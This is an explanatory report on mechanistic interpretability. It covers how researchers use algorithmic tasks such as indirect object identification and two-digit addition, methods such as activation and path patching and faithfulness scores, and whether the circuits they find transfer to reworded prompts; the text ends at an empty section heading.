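# Algorithmic tasks as a way to find mechanisms that language models also use in realistic settings

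## What algorithmic tasks are and why researchers study them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Many of their best-known studies of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, use very small problems, like repeating a string of symbols, choosing between two names, or adding two numbers. Nobody needs a language model to solve these problems, but researchers study them because a small problem with a definite answer makes the computation easier to find. They also hope that the model relies on the same computation when it continues a news story or writes a program. Studying the small problem alone cannot show whether it does in a given case.

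### The parts of a transformer

The standard design for a language model is the transformer, a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the design by following one token through the model. The model first turns the token into a vector (a list of numbers), which carries general information about the token and its position but nothing about its neighbours. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. At the end, the model converts the result into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

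Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any point is the original plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. Since every layer reads from the stream and writes to it, a component in layer 2 can pass information to a component in layer 9 even if the layers in between ignore it.

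An attention head, one of several that work side by side in an attention layer, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head adds the following to the stream at position $i$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The number $A_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that the head gives to position $j$ when it writes to position $i$, and for each $i$ the shares add up to one. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head reads from position $j$ and how it writes that information to position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it reads. A head can therefore do something as general as copying whichever token it attends to, whatever the text is about. This generality is one reason to think that a head found on a toy sentence might do the same thing in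 other text.

An MLP neuron, by contrast, works within a single position. MLP layers combine the information that attention heads have brought to that position and, as Beckmann and Queloz explain, add associated facts stored in the model's weights.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many interpretability studies use, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A given behaviour may depend on only some of them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied an image-recognition network, used the word "circuit" for a subgraph of the network consisting of a set of features (directions in a layer's activity) and the weighted connections between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a coarser definition for language models. It defined a circuit as the part of the model responsible for some behaviour, made up of whole components,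 such as attention heads, and the connections between them. This report uses the coarser definition, which ties a circuit to a behaviour and, in practice, to the prompts the researcher uses to elicit it.

### Three examples of algorithmic tasks

*We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) repeats the textbook definition of an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. An algorithmic task is a small task in which an exact rule determines the right answer.

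Copying a repeated sequence is one of the simplest algorithmic tasks. A model can do it by finding where the current token occurred before and outputting the token that came next. After A B C D A B C, for example, the answer is D. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. This is a hard test because the usual statistics about which word follows which don't help predict random tokens.

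Indirect object identification, or IOI, looks more like language. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues give a three-step algorithm that solves the task: identify all the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. John could also give the apple to "the" cashier or "his" sister, so the rule is exact only because the researchers ignore every continuation except the two names.

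In two-digit addition, the rules of arithmetic determine the correct answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, handles prompts such as "calc: 36+59=". Two numbers from 0 to 99 make only 10,000 possible problems, so the researchers could map the activity of the model's internal features across all of them.

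The addition study also shows that a task's rule can determine the answer without determining how a model computes it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combined the two to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got there, it described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Neither the correct answer nor the model's explanation revealed the algorithm, so the researchers had to examine its internal computations to find it.

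### Prompting a trained model, or training a model on the task

In these three examples, the researchers prompted an existing language model with the task. Researchers can instead train a small model from scratch on the task alone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The transformer used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

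The choice of model affects how directly a finding applies to realistic settings. GPT-2 small can process many kinds of text, so after studying IOI, researchers can check whether the same model uses the same heads on a paragraph from a novel. They can't run this check on a model trained only on modular addition. To learn whether language models also use a mechanism found in that model, they have to look for it again in a language model, which is a different network with different training.

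### From templated prompts to a general claim

Most studies of the prompting kind use templated prompts, which a researcher makes by filling slots in a fixed sentence frame. Wang and colleagues used 15 frames and filled them with random names, places and objects. The reasoning from such prompts to a claim about the model at large goes roughly like this:

1. The prompts call up a computation. The model picks the right answer far more often than chance would allow, so something inside it must produce that answer.
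2. The researcher locates the computation by removing components, or by swapping in their activity from another prompt (activation patching), and measuring what happens to the answer.
3. The researcher explains the computation by giving each component a job and testing whether it does that job.
4. The researcher claims that the same computation operates in other settings.

In the usual procedure, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, a researcher picks a task and a dataset, divides the model into components, separates the relevant ones from the rest, repeatedly guesses and tests what each one does, and finally checks the whole circuit. One common check is faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left intact. A researcher can complete all these steps successfully without trying a prompt from outside the chosen dataset.

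The claim about other settings therefore needs its own evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in terms of causal inference. An experiment that removes a circuit measures the effect on a particular score over a particular set of prompts. It supports the claim that removing the circuit changes the model's behaviour on those prompts, but it does not show that the circuit is the only set of components with this effect, or that the effect extends to other prompts. In the paper's example, changing a model's activity at some layer makes it refuse harmful requests. A researcher can then say that the change works under the conditions tested, but needs more evidence to call it *the* refusal mechanism or to expect it to work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).

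In the IOI study, for example, Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. Averaging erases what varies between sentences, such as which name the head was passing on, but preserves what they share, such as the fact that the head was passing on a name at all. Sentences from the same template share a lot, including two people, a place and a gift, always in the same grammatical order. If another part of the model works out that a name should come next, this experiment could easily miss it. The circuit describes how the model chooses between names in sentences that already have this form. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, raised a similar reservation in a February 2023 note, writing that the IOI analysis covers only a narrow part of the possible inputs.

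### Four things that may transfer

A finding transfers if it also holds outside the setting where researchers made it. "The finding" could mean the components, the algorithm they carry out, a prediction about behaviour, or the research method, and any of these can transfer without the others.

For components, the claim means that the same heads and neurons also matter on the new prompts, provided the model stays the same. Comparing different models requires first deciding which parts correspond, because the ninth head in some layer of GPT-2 small has no special relation to the ninth head of another network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several kinds of correspondence between model instances and tries the idea out on, among other things, when a certain type of attention head develops during training.

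An algorithm can carry over from one task to another even when the components that implement it change. Eberle and colleagues borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the algorithmic level (the steps) and the implementation level (the parts that carry them out), and they allow that one basic operation may have several implementations. The same kind of component can also play different roles in different tasks. An induction head normally finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output instead helps to mark a name as a repeat. Someone who knew only that induction heads were active on these sentences would have misjudged their role.

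People outside the field arguably care most about predictions of behaviour. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The three-step account of IOI yields such a prediction. If Mary's name also occurs twice, the step that removes repeated names should remove hers, and the model should do worse. Wang and colleagues used their account to construct sentences that would cause the model to make mistakes. But a correct prediction is weaker evidence than it may look, because someone who knew nothing about the circuit might also have guessed that extra names make the model do worse.

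The research method used on an algorithmic task can be useful even if nothing else learned from the task is. A researcher can learn how to analyze a network by studying modular addition without believing that language models apply Fourier transforms to ordinary sentences. But a method can also fail in a new setting. For example, a method that compares a model's scores for two names won't work on most sentences from a web page, because they don't contain such a pair.

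### The case for small tasks, and the worry

Researchers study algorithmic tasks mainly because they know the right answer, and often the plausible ways of reaching it, before examining the model. Eberle and colleagues give the example of finding a route through a network of connected points. Computer science has several standard search procedures for this, which visit the points in different orders, so a researcher knows what traces to look for. Small tasks also remove confounds. With random names, neither candidate is systematically favored, and random tokens have no grammar or topic that the model could use. Experiments are also easy to repeat, since a short script can write 100,000 IOI sentences.

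These advantages matter mainly if a model reuses mechanisms across tasks, and there is some reason to think it does. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that networks generalise through shared computation. An attention head that copies any token it attends to, for example, would be useful in many sentences. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they labelled deliberately speculative. Eberle and colleagues propose a research programme based on a similar idea, in which researchers would use simple tasks to collect a library of basic operations and then study how models combine them to solve larger problems.

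The worry is that the model does something different on ordinary text, and the controls that make the experiments clean are a reason to expect this. In an IOI sentence, only the repetition of John's name separates the two candidates. In a story, the plot may make it obvious who is getting the apple, and training on stories rewards a model for using the plot. The model could then predict "Mary" using a mechanism that the templated prompts never activate, either alone or together with the one that relies on the repeated name.

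Another concern is that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, so their successes are weak evidence of how hard it would be to find the circuit behind an arbitrary behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability", after the idea of looking for lost keys only where the light is good. They fear that a field which concentrates on toy models and selected subtasks will reward methods that fail in the real-world settings where safety is at stake. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) similarly criticises most work in the field as ad hoc interpretation of one fixed model on one fixed task. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their own published cases are selected. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the cases as existence proofs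 that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect, but cannot guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate in other contexts.

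## How an experiment with templated prompts works

The IOI study by Wang and colleagues is worth following in detail because other researchers have rerun its experiments with small changes so often that it is fairly clear which results depend on which choices. According to the study, GPT-2 small uses 26 attention heads to complete IOI sentences. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, some reduce attention to that name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. The experiments behind this explanation depend heavily on templates.

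### Building the prompts

One of the frames is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", where [A] is the right answer. Wang and colleagues filled the name slots from a list of 100 English first names and the other slots from a list of 20 common words. They also used the frames with the first two names swapped, so the repeated name comes first in some sentences and second in others.

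Every name, place and object is a single token. GPT-2 small scores only the next token, so with one-token names a researcher can read the whole answer from one prediction. If the correct name were split into three tokens, the scores after "gave an apple to" would cover only the first, which several names might share.

One-token words also give all sentences from a frame the same length, so the tenth token always plays the same grammatical role, and a researcher can average a head's activity at that position over many sentences. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that such averaging makes sense only if each position means the same thing in every example. The 15 IOI frames don't fully align with each other, so Wang and colleagues picked five token roles that all the frames share: the indirect object (Mary), the first mention of the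 subject (John), the token after it, the second mention of John, and the last token of the prompt.

Ordinary text doesn't line up like this. Haklay and colleagues propose labelling stretches of text by role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another count as the same position. The sentences then no longer need to be the same length, but they still need to contain the same roles in the same order.

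Other tasks have similar constraints. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) edited a set of questions about coloured objects so that they all had the same number of tokens. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) allowed only numbers and sums that fit in one token in its addition prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of finding circuits, left two of its four models out of the arithmetic test because those models split numbers into digits.

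### Scoring the answer

The experiments also need a wrong answer to compare with the right one. In IOI this is the repeated name, and the score is the logit difference:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56. On a sentence with this difference, the model gives Mary about 35 times the probability it gives John, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$.

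Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer for two main reasons. A component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change the difference, so the score excludes whatever makes the model expect a name at all. Logits also come from a running sum, so contributions roughly add up. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name adds 1 to the logit difference, regardless of what other heads do. Its effect on probability would depend on the starting probability, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

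The choice of score can affect which parts of a model seem to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of the subject looked considerably more important by probability than by logit difference. Logit difference also has a weakness, because it goes up when the wrong answer loses support, even if the right answer gains none. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise computing several scores and checking the two logits separately.

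### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with three different names. An average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, since this happens in every IOI sentence.

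Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on one particular contrast prompt. For IOI, the steps are:

1. Choose a contrast prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John".
2. Run the model on the contrast prompt and save its internal activity.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite one component, say a head at the last token, with the saved value. Everything after that component is free to change.
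4. Measure how far the logit difference has moved from its normal value.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Equal length matters most in step 3. The saved value for the second "John" has to go where the second "John" is, and an extra token in one prompt would shift everything after it.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying activity from the original prompt into a run on the contrast prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that overwriting the original run shows which components the model needs to keep its answer, while overwriting the contrast run shows which components are enough to restore it. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Breaking one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model instead needs both heads, breaking either one destroys the answer, but restoring just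 one has no effect. A researcher who patches one head at a time in only one direction can therefore miss important heads.

Patching can only locate components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Like averaging within a template, it misses computations that both prompts require, such as predicting that a name comes next. Patching can therefore isolate one computation among many, and its results depend on the contrast prompt. The table adapts examples from Heimersheim and Nanda, in which the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

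| Names in the contrast prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer is John, in the other position | Where the model represents the right name or its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer is John, in the position Mary had | The name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name repeats | Detection of the repeated name |
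| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name changes and none repeats | All parts that depend on the names |

Wang and colleagues used contrast prompts like those in the bottom row. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) changed only the second "John" to a third name, as in the row above. Both studies call their task IOI, although their experiments isolate somewhat different computations. Mueller and colleagues say that the contrast prompt largely defines the task.

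### Path patching and the circuit it found

When a researcher patches a head, every later component can respond to the change, so a drop in the logit difference doesn't show whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, which can be the final output or the input to another head:

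1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrast prompt, and save the activity from both runs.
2. Run it on the original prompt again. Give the sender its value from the contrast prompt, and hold every other head at its value from the original prompt. Let the MLP layers recompute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver would get as input in this run. Since the other heads can't react, any change in this input came from the sender without passing through another head.
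4. Run the model on the original prompt one last time with the recorded input at the receiver, let everything after the receiver recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They started at the output and worked backwards, first looking for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

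Three heads in the later layers had the largest direct positive effect on the logit difference. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the right name, and they seemed to copy whatever they attended to. To check this, the researchers passed names through the matrices that determine what these heads write. The name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three the Name Mover Heads. Two other heads had the opposite effect, making the right name less likely.

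The researchers next asked why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John. A head's attention to each earlier position depends on how well the key vector there matches a query vector computed at the head's own position. By path patching into the Name Movers' queries, the researchers found four more heads, which they called S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). When they patched the outputs of these heads, the Name Movers attended less to Mary and more to the first "John".

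The S-Inhibition Heads pass on both which name repeats and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences in which only one of them differed. Replacing John with a random name lowered the mean logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position information lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred John. GPT-2 small seems to solve the task mainly by avoiding a position in the sentence and less by avoiding a name. The three-step algorithm is compatible with this but does not imply it.

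Path patching also found earlier heads that detect the repetition. Three Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Four induction heads attend to the token just after the first "John". Two Previous Token Heads help them by copying information about each token to the token after it. Three of these nine heads have more spread-out attention, so the evidence for them is weaker, and the researchers call them "fuzzy".

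When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads, which brought the total to 26 heads in seven classes. With this ablation alone, they might have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues tested its 26 heads with every MLP layer intact. In a separate experiment, removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The task therefore depends on the MLP layers in some way that the circuit doesn't explain.

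### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every component it tests. This is manageable for 144 heads, but Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, and larger models have far more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If $a$ is a component's activity on the original prompt and $a'$ its activity on the contrast prompt, the estimated effect of patching is

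$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the component's activity changes slightly. Multiplying it by the actual change in activity gives the estimate. In an invented example, the activity goes from 2 to 5 and the derivative is −0.4, so the estimated effect is 3 × −0.4 = −1.2. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) obtained the estimates for every connection from two forward runs and one backward run, the pass that computes derivatives.

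The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a'$, which is often not true. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the estimates and the true effects of patching ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. Ranking connections by these estimates was still better overall at recovering circuits that people had found by hand than an older method that patches connections one at a time.

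The estimate fails badly where the derivative is close to zero, because a connection can then score near zero even if patching it would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the derivative over five points between the contrast prompt and the original. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes near-zero derivatives as a known failure of the plain method. The averaged version did best overall in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, who also found that exact patching does not always do better than attribution patching. On IOI, plain attribution patching almost matched exact patching in GPT-2 small. In Qwen-2.5, a newer model, attribution patching was clearly better, possibly because exact patching is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples.

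### Calculating faithfulness

To measure the faithfulness of a circuit $C$, a researcher ablates everything outside it. Rai and colleagues, like Mueller and colleagues, calculate the score as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the logit difference of the full model, $m(C)$ the logit difference with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the logit difference with every component ablated. Suppose $m(M) = 4.0$, $m(C) = 3.3$ and $m(\varnothing) = 0.5$. The faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the logit difference lost when every component is ablated.

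Now suppose the researcher left out a head that normally lowers the right name's score. Without it, the circuit might score 4.7, and the faithfulness would be (4.7 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 1.2. This circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the model does, so it describes the model less accurately than a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 would. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) gives a much higher faithfulness, 3.48, for a circuit that processes one type of ambiguous sentence.

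The baseline $m(\varnothing)$ also affects what a faithfulness score means. If the contrast prompt swaps the roles of Mary and John, the fully ablated model prefers John about as strongly as the full model prefers Mary, so its score might be −4.0. A circuit with no preference between the names would score 0, which gives a faithfulness of (0 + 4.0) / (4.0 + 4.0) = 0.5. If the baseline were near zero, the same faithfulness would mean that the circuit had about half of the full model's preference for Mary.

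Wang and colleagues used a simpler calculation without a baseline. Their circuit's mean logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the difference. Omitting the baseline probably matters little. If every head is fixed at its average over three-name sentences, no information about the names in a particular sentence can reach the last token, so the logit difference should average about zero.

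Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reran the test on the same circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that other choices make a large difference. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, even though Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections. Scores were lower when they swapped in activity from single contrast prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position. Some of these choices have no correct answer. Mean ablation tests only whether a circuit can choose between names, while zero ablation also tests whether it can work out that a name should come next.

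Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A score can get this large when the full model barely prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The 87% is an average, so it would change if the same sentence frames were mixed in different proportions.

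A good score also doesn't mean that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that lower the right name's logit, was about as faithful as the full one. They therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved alike when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found one that produced a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. GPT-2 small must have other ways of doing the task that the 26 heads in the circuit don't include.

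The size of a circuit also depends on how much faithfulness the researcher requires. In one model in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an IOI circuit needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A claim that a model does IOI with a small circuit is hard to assess without knowing the threshold.

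### What the design leaves untested

In all 15 frames, one person gives or says something to another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), which extended path patching to arbitrary sets of paths, treats the dataset as part of the behaviour that an experiment explains. On this view, how GPT-2 small handles other wordings is a separate question, which later researchers took up.

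Wang and colleagues went slightly beyond their frames when they tested the prediction that a second mention of Mary would confuse the model. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. This is decent evidence that the model relies on repetition outside the original frames. But the S-Inhibition Heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, which never happens in the original sentences, and the researchers say they don't fully understand what the model does in this case.

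Another gap is that many researchers discard the prompts that the model gets wrong, although Wang and colleagues averaged over all their sentences. Mueller and colleagues discarded them in the part of their benchmark that looks for individual variables, such as the carried 1 in addition. Haklay and colleagues kept only valid predictions in a test on completing years, and Hanna and colleagues dropped prompts that were hard for GPT-2 small in a test on word categories. Filtering is reasonable if the aim is to explain how a model gets something right, but the resulting circuit may not help explain mistakes, which are often what a user most wants to understand.

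Even on IOI, models fail more often than the 99.3% figure suggests, because that figure comes from comparing only the two names. Mueller and colleagues took the model's top-ranked token as its answer and measured 92% accuracy on their own IOI sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% and studies the failures as well as the successes.

An experiment that measures one prediction at one position also can't test longer answers. Many real names take several tokens, and a natural continuation might be "his sister Mary" or "the woman behind the counter". To write these, a model has to keep track of whom it means while it produces other words. The experiment can't show how the model does this or whether it uses the same heads.

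Finally, the heads may have other functions. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of 100 random tokens, and most of the Name Movers and their backups helped to predict the next token there too, although the text had no sentences or indirect objects. Merullo and colleagues later found that a larger version of GPT-2 uses many of the same heads for both IOI and their coloured-objects task. The Name Movers may be more general copying heads that seem specific to names because the answer to every IOI prompt is a name.

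## Changing the wording while keeping the task

The three-step algorithm for IOI hardly depends on wording, so it should work on any text with two names, one of them repeated. Researchers have tested claims like this by keeping the rule that determines the right answer and changing other parts of the prompt. Some run the original circuit on the new prompts, while others search for a new circuit and compare it with the old one. The two approaches can give different results, because a search may return a different circuit even when the model's computation hasn't changed.

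### Repeating the right name

Wang and colleagues had confused the full model by repeating Mary's name as well as John's. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences. In one set they inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and in another they also added "Mary sat on a bench". If the circuit removes every repeated name, it should have no answer left in either set, but if it suppresses whichever name occurs most often, it should produce "John" in the second.

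GPT-2 small still gave Mary a higher logit than the other name, though by a smaller margin. The original circuit's margin was larger than the model's. The table gives the mean logit differences over 200 sentences of each kind.

| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

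A circuit is supposed to match the model, but on the last set this circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the model's. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit got the right answer would miss this and conclude that it generalises very well.

The circuit does so well because of the ablation that researchers use to test it. The IOI circuit is defined at specific token positions, and it includes a route from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. It has no such route from any other name, because no other name repeats in the original sentences. On the new sentences, the ablation therefore removes the evidence that Mary repeats too. The evidence of John's repetition remains, so the S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from John and the Name Movers copy "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject, and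 describe it as a by-product of the test. One S-Inhibition Head splits its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but gives John more than twice as much attention as Mary in the isolated circuit.

The full model has no such help, and it is less clear how it gets the answer right. Two other S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be enough to produce the right answer. The model also does better when Mary comes first, and the researchers trace this to an early head that attends mainly to whichever name appeared first. They leave a fuller explanation to later work.

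They also repeated the path patching on the new sentences to see which parts of the model matter there. Only the same 26 heads had large effects. The circuit needed 10 connections beyond the original 110 to carry information from the second "Mary", and another 10 for the third. With these additions, it kept 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference on the two sets.

So the heads transferred to the new wording, but the stated algorithm did not. It would fit the results better to say that the heads collect signs of repetition for each name and that these signs compete, with order and position affecting which name wins. However, the new sentences still all end with John giving something to someone, so they don't show what the heads do when Mary *receives* an apple from John.

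### Failures on the original sentences

The circuit can also fail without any change of wording. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases within the original task instead of the average. They tested three published circuits: the one for IOI, one that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"), and one that a four-layer model uses to name the next parameter in Python documentation ("docstring"). For each task they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 contrast prompts, which gave a million pairs. They then compared the outputs of the model $M$ and the circuit $C$ over all tokens $t$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

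$$D(M \parallel C) = \sum_t M(t) \log \frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the circuit and the model give every token the same probability, and it becomes large when the circuit gives little probability to a token that the model favours. For IOI, the mean was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. In the worst-case prompt, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them".

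Six of the ten worst IOI cases involve a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but activate when the gift is romantic. This can't be the whole explanation, since the other four cases involve basketballs. The dataset contained only eight objects, so it provides little evidence about how the circuit would handle most gifts.

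In eight of the ten cases the circuit's top answer was "them", which probably comes from the contrast prompts. In one of these, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone, so "them" is a natural ending. The logit difference between two names ignores "them", so this failure is partly on a task the IOI circuit was never meant to perform. But the circuit also failed by the original standard. It did better on average when the researchers matched the place and object in each pair of prompts, as in the original dataset, but in its worst cases it still gave a name from the contrast prompt or repeated the subject's name with high confidence.

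The docstring circuit had a similar weakness. Seven of its ten worst cases shared a contrast prompt that had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the actual prompt didn't contain it. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Those cases were also predictable, because they involved start years such as 1694, which leave few valid answers.

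### Comparing 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues tested rewording across more tasks and models. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (three people instead of two), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the domain (single letters instead of names). They used GPT-2 small and two newer, larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each variant, they searched for a circuit made up of the top 5% of the model's connections, then ran it on the other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

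| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated pattern, transferred every time. IOI transferred least often, with only 3 of its 21 pairs transferring both ways.

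In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. The rule for answering is the same wherever the object appears in the list. But in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.27 can prefer the wrong object, so the score does not mean "about a quarter of the right answer". In the earlier example, where the logit difference is 4 for the full model and −4 for the fully ablated one, a faithfulness of 0.93 corresponds to a logit difference of 3.4, and 0.27 corresponds to −1.8.

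Transfer weakened gradually as the positions got further apart. Overlap also fell, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. Several mechanisms probably contribute at every position, in proportions that change along the list, rather than one mechanism replacing another at some point. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work consistent with this, which found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where a previous study had identified a single circuit.

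### One circuit that contains two mechanisms

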